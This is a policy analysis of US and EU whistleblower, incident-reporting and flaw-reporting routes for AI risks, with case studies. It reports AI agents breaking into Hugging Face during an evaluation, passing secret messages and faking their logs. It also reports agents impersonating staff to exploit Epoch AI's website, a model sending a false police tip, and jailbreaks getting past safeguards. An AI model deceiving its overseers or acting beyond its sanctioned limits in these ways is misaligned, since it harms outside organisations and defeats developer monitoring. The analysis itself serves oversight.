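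Securities law is one of the better-developed areas of US whistleblower law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, can pay rewards to people who report securities fraud. It also forbids companies from impeding anyone from reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024 whistleblowers invoked that rule in a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI, alleging that the company's agreements made staff waive their right to a reward and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

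That complaint suited the SEC because officials could read the agreements and decide whether they broke the rule without knowing anything about the safety of OpenAI's models. A report that a model helps people make pathogens would be much harder for the SEC to use. It would need a link to investors, such as a company telling them that its safeguards blocked this kind of help when its own tests showed that they did not.

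The SEC's known AI cases are of this kind. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes settled charges against two investment advisers for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. The article also mentions the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. An insider might use it if a developer had lied about a model's safety to win a federal contract. Both laws can make a company pay for a false statement, but neither authorizes officials to test the model or take it off the market.

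### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill responds to severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage AI workers from disclosing information to the federal government.

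Legal 500 describes the bill as covering current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies. They would need a reasonable belief that they were reporting one of two things:

- An AI security vulnerability is, broadly, a failure or lapse in security that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it.
- An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with the development or use of AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to the public.

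Under the bill, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to Legisletter's summary, *S. 1792*. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. Claims would have to be filed within six years, according to Legal 500. Employers could not force a dispute into private arbitration under a clause signed before it arose.

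The bill has many supporters but has made little progress. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since.

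If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has backers in both parties, so it could still pass, but new committee leaders may have other priorities.

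*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports on another federal proposal, a House package that would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years, and the office of one of the package's authors said it would apply to the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The package might override SB 53's whistleblower chapter along with the rest of that law. Section 740 would probably survive because it is a general employment law.

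### Arguments about the federal bill

Employers could object that a "substantial and specific danger" is too vague a test for an industry in which experts disagree about almost every risk. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the phrase has been part of federal whistleblower law for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They consider the bill broader than SB 53, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and better suited to uncertain risks. New York may soon provide better evidence of whether the test is too vague, since employers there are already subject to a nearly identical one.

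A more difficult objection is that an employee who reported a security flaw to Congress might have to explain how to exploit it, and congressional offices are not set up to store that kind of information. This is a good reason to specify how recipients should handle dangerous material, but it doesn't justify leaving the employee unprotected, because an employee who fears dismissal may stay silent or leak the same details to somebody less careful.

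Some of the bill's supporters think it should go further. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the defence bill version because, in their reading, it extends protection to contractors, though Legal 500 finds contractors in the original bill too. They also want Congress to use tools from other whistleblower laws to address more of the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. They point to the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which led to SEC rules against the tactics companies used to buy silence. The AI bill offers no rewards like the SEC's, and a promise of back pay may not be enough to persuade someone with $2 million in equity at stake to report.

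### An engineer who sees a danger that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer who works on training speed, and has no responsibility for safety, notices that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The engineer's managers know this but intend to release the model without further safeguards. The company has followed its published framework, which sets a lax threshold for this risk, and has made no false statements to the public or its investors. The table shows how each law would treat a report to the government.

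| Law | Would it protect the engineer? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Probably not, because the engineer is not a covered employee | Job duties that include managing this kind of risk |
| Section 1102.5 (California) | No, because there is no violation to report | Signs that the company had departed from its framework |
| Section 740 (New York) | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | A judge finding the belief in a danger unreasonable |
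| Federal securities law | No | False statements to investors about the model's safety |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably, because managers failed to respond to the danger | Adequate new safeguards before the release |

The engineer's protection therefore depends heavily on where they work. In New York, the engineer could email a supervisor, keep a copy, wait a reasonable time and then write to the Attorney General. Since the managers already know and have decided not to act, the engineer may be able to skip the email. A colleague at the same company's San Francisco office could also use the New York portal, but section 740 may not apply to a job in California.

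The Californian engineer should first read the company's framework closely. These documents contain many commitments, and if the company has broken one, the engineer can report a violation under section 1102.5. The engineer could also tell a colleague on the safety team about the danger, and the colleague could then make a protected report. But SB 53 would protect only the colleague, and the company might still punish the engineer for raising the matter.

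Even the New York engineer's protected report may achieve little, because the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking the law, and this company has not broken any. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model on the EU market for systemic risks without alleging a breach. But section 740 lists only American public bodies, so the engineer would not be protected for reporting to the AI Office instead.

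## Incident reports and who is allowed to file them

Someone filing an incident report, unlike someone filing a complaint, doesn't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule. But something must already have happened, so an engineer who fears what an unreleased model could do can't file a report on that basis alone. Lawmakers have mostly placed the duty to file on developers, who have the logs and know which model was running. Developers also have the most to lose from reporting, so it matters whether anyone else can file.

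Experts disagree about what counts as an incident. The definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Most official definitions are narrower. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the definitions in the AI Act and from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, require harm to have occurred.

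### What developers must report, and how soon

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice gives developers who sign it two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms.

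Under California's SB 53, frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", a term the law also uses to decide which employees it protects. The California Legislature's text defines the term slightly more narrowly for reporting, where the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, not if it only damages property. The other three kinds of incident are catastrophic harm, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer, which is the only kind that can trigger a report before any harm occurs. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*, legislators weakened a duty to report hacking in an earlier version of the bill so that it applies only when physical harm occurs.

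New York's RAISE Act originally defined safety incidents in terms of the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the final version adopts California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

| | EU (Article 55 and the code) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
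|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious harm; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Four events, of which three require harm | California's definition |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
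| Can outsiders file? | No published form for incidents | Yes | Unclear, as the state's portal appears to be for developers |

In California, the 24-hour report goes to an authority appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. SB 53 requires all frontier developers to report, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so if the developer's annual revenue is $500 million or less.

California's deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define "discover", according to Mondaq. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore report very late without missing a deadline. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. An outsider who receives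 such a tip may know about it months before the developer does.

### What the public can send to California

In California, SB 53 requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to set up a way for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. In January 2026 Cal OES had only contact details and no official reporting system, according to Mondaq. It now has a secure online portal. Its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal and invites both groups to submit incidents confidentially.

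Under SB 53, the report must include:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and damages a water company's equipment, injuring a worker. The water company can give the date, describe what happened and cite the injury. But it may not know which model was responsible, whether that model was trained with enough computing power to qualify as a frontier model, or whether the developer was using it internally. The law doesn't specify what the Office should do if the sender can't provide these details.

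The Office must review reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. It has no duty to reply to either group. It can pass reports on to other state and federal bodies, and the Attorney General can do the same with reports from employees.

The reports are exempt from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. The exemption is sensible for a report that describes how a model got past its developer's safeguards, but it does not make the sender anonymous. The law doesn't expressly stop officials from telling the developer who sent the report. The exemption applies only to the Office's copy, so it does not forbid the sender from publishing the same evidence.

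The Office's web page gives no counts or summaries of the reports it has received. From 1 January 2027, the Office, like the Attorney General, must produce an annual summary for the legislature and the governor. The summary covers only incidents the Office has reviewed, so public submissions that officials never open may not appear in the figures.

Without figures, legislators cannot tell whether a lack of news means few incidents have occurred or developers are not reporting them. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

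### How the Hugging Face breach became public

The best-known test of these rules came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking abilities. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

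OpenAI then gave two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to investigate. In a report published in late August, they found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. The public therefore learned much less about what the company knew than about what the agents did.

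### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for the three events that require harm. The agents broke into another company's systems, but no reports have emerged of injuries or of damage near the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

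It is harder to say whether SB 53's provision on deception applies. Agents that fake their logs may well be deceiving their developer to get around its monitoring. The breach happened during an evaluation, but the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit that kind of deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. The deception must also be shown to have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI owed California a report, though the Office does not appear to have accepted that argument.

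Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of the breach shows that state officials can act without an incident report, but he announced the investigation after OpenAI had made the incident public.

### What OpenAI told EU authorities

OpenAI told the European Commission about the breach before making it public. In The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Commission official says that OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the Commission "bilaterally" and will supply more information. The official added that the Commission would decide whether to follow up more formally. These statements don't make clear whether OpenAI filed a formal report under Article 55 or only briefed officials.

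In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Act required a report of the Hugging Face breach but may not require one for future incidents. One reason for doubt is that Article 3 defines a serious incident as something that goes wrong with an AI system, whereas Article 55 places the reporting duty on the provider of a model. Another is that a break-in can be alarming without causing serious harm to anyone's property or health.

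OpenAI's handling of two other cases suggests that the duty is unclear in practice. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a notice board. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about this case but would not say when. The next day, Hennis (2026) questioned in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* whether the Act had required OpenAI to file the report.

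OpenAI did not file a formal report about another security incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

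The Commission later put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them from the scientific panel, but officials still rely on the companies' own answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The German case supports their argument, because outside researchers could count the agents' edits without OpenAI's help.

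### Which routes were open to Hugging Face

Hugging Face had strong evidence because the agents had been inside its own systems. It could have used California's portal, if a company counts as a member of the public, but it would have had to explain why the breach was a critical safety incident. The Office would have had no duty to read the report, and it did not think the breach qualified.

In the EU, the model's provider files the incident report, so Hugging Face could not file one under Article 55. Neither of the AI Office's complaint procedures would have helped. The general tool excludes Article 55, and the other procedure is for downstream providers, which a company does not become when somebody else's model hacks it. Hugging Face might qualify as a downstream provider for another reason, such as offering a product built on an OpenAI model, but that would be unrelated to its evidence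 about the break-in.

The code of practice encourages developers to look for incidents in press reports and research papers, and to tell outsiders about any channels for reporting directly to the authorities. That last step is less useful than it could be because the AI Office has not published a channel for outsiders' incident reports.

Like any other victim of hacking, Hugging Face could go to the police or a national cybersecurity agency. If the intruders had reached personal data, it might have had to notify a data protection authority. These bodies can investigate the intrusion and help the victim secure its systems. But they don't enforce the AI Act, and they may have little reason to ask why OpenAI's test environment failed or whether it could fail again.

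Hugging Face is also better placed to report an attack than most outside victims. Its security staff noticed the attack, and officials and journalists already know the company. Volunteers who run a small wiki may have the same kind of evidence but not know how to interpret it or whom to contact.

### A near miss during an outside test

In October 2026, AI agents impersonated staff and tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. The agents were taking part in a safety evaluation by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three such events and reports that the agents did not access any private data.

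These events are good evidence of risk because they suggest that agents may act against a real organisation during a test, and that an evaluator's safeguards may not stop them. If the website had been less secure, Epoch AI might have had a data breach to report.

But the events would probably not trigger a report under the EU or California rules. The agents caused no serious harm, and pretending to be someone's staff is not the same as deceiving the model's developer. The evaluator that ran the test has no duty to report under SB 53 or Article 55 because it is not the developer. Trajectory Labs or Epoch AI could still write to California's Office of Emergency Services, but either would struggle to explain why the events met the definition. Epoch AI published its own account, though nothing required it to.

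Incident rules are even less useful to a university researcher who finds that a model helps with making a pathogen. The researcher has shown what the model can do, but nobody has tried to use that capability, so there has been no near miss. Even a rule that required developers to report every near miss would leave this evidence out.

SB 53 gives California some information about risks before harm occurs. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Only the developers contribute to these summaries, so any danger they have overlooked will be missing.

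### Proposals to widen the rules

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara in September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. It also criticises the EU rules, which do not require an independent investigation after an incident or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The brief recommends:

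- requiring developers to report near misses
- covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
- requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- making it easier to tell whose agent was responsible
- specifying what data developers must preserve
- piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would limit the legal consequences of reporting early and candidly
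- making developers plan how to fix failures, checking that they do so, and sharing the lessons across the industry

Better attribution would help outsiders most, although none of the seven recommendations would by itself let them file a report with a regulator. The agents on the German wiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, but a victim may have only an unfamiliar address in a log. If victims could trace an agent to its developer, they would know whom to warn and could give a regulator a much more useful report.

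The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, published a report on SB 53 in November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The report concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also lists how to triage that information as one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which will have to make that choice.

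Careful triage could make the public's reports much more valuable. Officials could read submissions with server logs or a repeated experiment before those with only a single screenshot. If they set all public reports aside because the law does not require them to read any, California's portal will achieve little.

In August OpenAI also proposed that California require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face breach fits that description closely. But a developer required only to monitor could detect such an incident without telling the state, unless legislators also changed the list of reportable events.

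The federal government has moved closer to GovAI's position. In October 2026 a White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses and creates channels for sharing information about them with the agencies.

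Federal rules could also reduce the number of incident reports California receives. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal law or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules, even if that law or document does not require developers to report to California. The state would then need another way to obtain the reports.

### Objections to wider reporting duties

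Developers may reasonably fear that a candid report will be used as evidence against them. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. If candid reports expose companies to penalties, they will write less down and have lawyers edit the rest. A safe harbor could reduce this problem, but reporting an incident should not shield a developer from the consequences of recklessness that led to it. A more limited safe harbor could bar officials from using the report itself to impose a penalty but let them prove the same facts with other evidence.

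This objection is a weak argument against letting outsiders report, because a researcher who describes someone else's model is not admitting fault. Outside reports would also make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, since officials might hear about the incident anyway.

A wider duty could also produce more reports than officials can read. Agents make mistakes constantly, and if a company had to report every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file, the important cases would be hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, stresses getting timely, actionable information to the right people. One possible limit is the federal definition of a near miss, which requires a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers could report the less serious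 events together every few months, as they already do in California with their assessments of internal use.

Others doubt that more reports from the largest developers would solve the problem. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the cost and computing power of training. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June 2026 that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They add that models may mislead testers and investigators, and that no agreed standards exist for documenting or analysing incidents. Collecting more unreliable reports might give officials false confidence.

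Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy models, because the developer of a downloadable model often cannot see what happens to it. That is also a strong reason to accept reports from outsiders. If a copy running on someone else's computer attacks another company, the developer may have no logs, and the victim may be the only one with evidence who is willing to come forward.

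## Routes through developers, the press, legislators and support groups

The university researcher with the pathogen evidence has no suitable official route. People in that position usually tell the developer, publish what they found or write to a politician. Insiders sometimes do the same, often with help from a support group. A developer can fix a model faster than any regulator, and publicity may push officials to act, but none of these recipients can force an authority to examine the evidence.

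### Flaw reports to developers

People file flaw reports to tell a developer that its model has a reproducible safety or security defect. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, so the pathogen evidence qualifies.

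They compared 12 systems for reporting flaws and incidents and found that only three accept anonymous reports. The table shows seven of the 12. The companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding defects. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University, helps companies coordinate when a defect affects several of them.

| Where the report goes | What it covers | Anonymous reports? | Public disclosure allowed? |
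|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents in its own systems | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | No | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | Yes |
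| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents in any system | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | Yes |

CISA is the only public authority in the table, and it has no power to regulate AI models.

The pathogen researcher may struggle to find a form that accepts the finding. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for outside reports and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Attacks that copy a model were in scope 90% of the time, but harmful output only 45% and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, only 27%. Companies that build models were more likely than others to explain which AI reports they wanted. Google, for example, directs reports of prohibited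 content to channels other than its vulnerability programme.

A flaw may also affect several developers, because the same prompt can get past the safeguards of different models. The researcher then has to fill in a separate form for each developer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

Their solution, also called FLARE-AI, is a single form. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Only six fields are required. The sender can download the report or send it to any combination of developers, security agencies and databases, and by default the system keeps no copy. The designers consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

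FLARE-AI does not format reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, although some organisations on its list have their own channels for forwarding reports to authorities. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a system that could send reports to regulators directly. A coordination centre would tag each report by subject, and recipients would subscribe to the tags they needed. For example, Meta could receive every report about one of its Llama models, and a government agency every report about cybersecurity.

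### When a flaw report reaches a regulator

Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires developers to forward every flaw report to an authority, but developers that have signed the EU's code of practice may have to pass on the substance of a serious one. According to the European Commission's text of the code, they agree to monitor their models after release, and its suggested methods include bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels. They must also update their Model Report, the risk assessment they send to the AI Office, if new developments suggest it is materially inaccurate. They must give the Office access to the update within five business days of its confirmation, without redactions unless national security law requires them.

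A convincing report of an unassessed pathogen risk should therefore reach the Office eventually, in the developer's words. But the developer judges whether the finding is serious enough to require an update, and officials may never see the original data or learn who made the finding.

A flaw report also creates a dated record that somebody warned the developer. If the Office later uses Article 91 to ask what the developer knew, that record could supply the proof of knowledge that the researcher's evidence lacked, so the researcher has good reason to keep a copy of the report and any acknowledgement.

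The main disadvantage of reporting a problem to the developer first is that the developer may block the exact prompts before an official can try them. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that most developers were not open enough about changes to their models and filters, which made results hard to reproduce. Before telling the developer, a researcher who hopes to interest a regulator later should record the model version and ask another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

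### Lawsuits, account bans and missing evidence

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour often means asking it for things its developer's terms of service prohibit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist who investigated whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. A suspension could harm an academic more than a rejected report would if their other projects depend on the same account.

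Researchers in the United States also risk lawsuits. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, though whether tricking a chatbot counts is legally complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows claims against people who get around technical protections for copyrighted works. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI moved to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

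The 2024 paper proposed two voluntary safe harbours. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its disclosure rules. The developer must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, or independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension, to keep malicious users from exploiting this promise.

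OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft, though exactly what it covered remained unclear. No company's promise can prevent a criminal prosecution. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* was still calling for protection against lawsuits and suspensions, and noted that developers could offer much of it by contract without waiting for legislation.

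These risks limit what regulators can learn, because researchers avoid some subjects. Longpre and colleagues described researchers choosing milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and text over images. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, which people could download and test without fear of losing an account, and on models from OpenAI, which often enforced its rules loosely. These observations came from informal conversations among researchers who had stayed in the field, so they probably understate how many people the risks deterred. A regulator that receives few reports about a developer should not assume that the developer's models are safer, since the company may be quicker to ban testers.

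Some evidence is illegal to hold. In many places, possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even for someone who generated it to document a flaw. An outsider testing for breaches of the EU's new ban on systems that reproducibly generate such material could therefore commit an offence with every successful test. Of the 12 reporting systems in the 2026 comparison, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this problem.

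### What the code of practice promises evaluators

The code of practice also contains a safe harbour. Developers who sign it agree to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Evaluators should also get access to the model's chains of thought (its written reasoning), if these exist, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. With that version, the pathogen researcher could see what the model can do once somebody defeats its filters.

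The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not take legal or technical action against evaluators because of their testing or because they publish the results, provided that they:

- do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
- do not deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety
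- do not use the findings to threaten the company or anyone else
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

Under that procedure, the developer can normally delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings. It can delay longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Security researchers commonly wait 90 days before publishing, so the code's limit is fairly generous to evaluators.

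These terms appear to cover only evaluators the developer gives access to. The developer must publish its selection criteria, but it still chooses the evaluators. A university researcher who uses an ordinary account can't safely rely on the promise, even if their work is just as careful. The promise covers testing and publication but doesn't mention reports to an authority. The limit on delays concerns publication, so a developer would struggle to justify using it to stop an evaluator from telling the AI Office immediately, but an evaluator should check the access agreement before signing.

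The code has separate provisions for evaluations within a developer's risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises them as requiring qualified independent evaluators unless the developer has shown the model to be similarly safe, or cannot find any after reasonable efforts. These evaluators follow strict confidentiality rules, so the public may learn little from their work. Officials may learn more, because the developer must explain in the Model Report whether and how the evaluators' input influenced its decision to go ahead.

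### Publishing the findings

Researchers can reach officials by publishing, without anyone's permission, and the Commission has acknowledged that it learned of some incidents from the press. Publication might also prompt a developer to file an incident report. It is unclear whether this happened in the German wiki case, because the Commission has not revealed when it received OpenAI's report.

Publishing gives the author no confidentiality, although a journalist may agree to keep a source anonymous. Publishing also gives independent researchers no special protection from lawsuits or account bans.

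A paper about a dangerous capability has to leave out the details that would be most useful to officials. The pathogen researcher could responsibly publish a success rate and a general description of the method, but not the prompts. An official who wanted to repeat the experiment would have to ask the researcher for the prompts, and no official has a duty to ask.

### METR's review of Anthropic

An outsider can learn much more with a developer's cooperation, but the developer may then control what the public sees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the research organisation METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could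 be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from the company's use of AI in its research.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which is one of the things a regulator would most want to check.

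METR also reviewed the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models.

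Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for not publishing the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a regulator that has to protect confidential information.

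Outside reviewers can help readers judge what a public report leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a statement that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report disclosed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and gave its view of what the company had left out of the public version.

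No authority appears to have announced any action over the November findings. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the redacted evidence under Article 91. California's Attorney General might also be interested, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although understating the pace of research may not count as one. It is unclear whether METR's agreement with Anthropic would let it give either authority the full version. METR is based in California, where SB 53's protection for employees does not clearly extend to outside evaluators.

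### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. In posts on X, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade but considered it low for current models.

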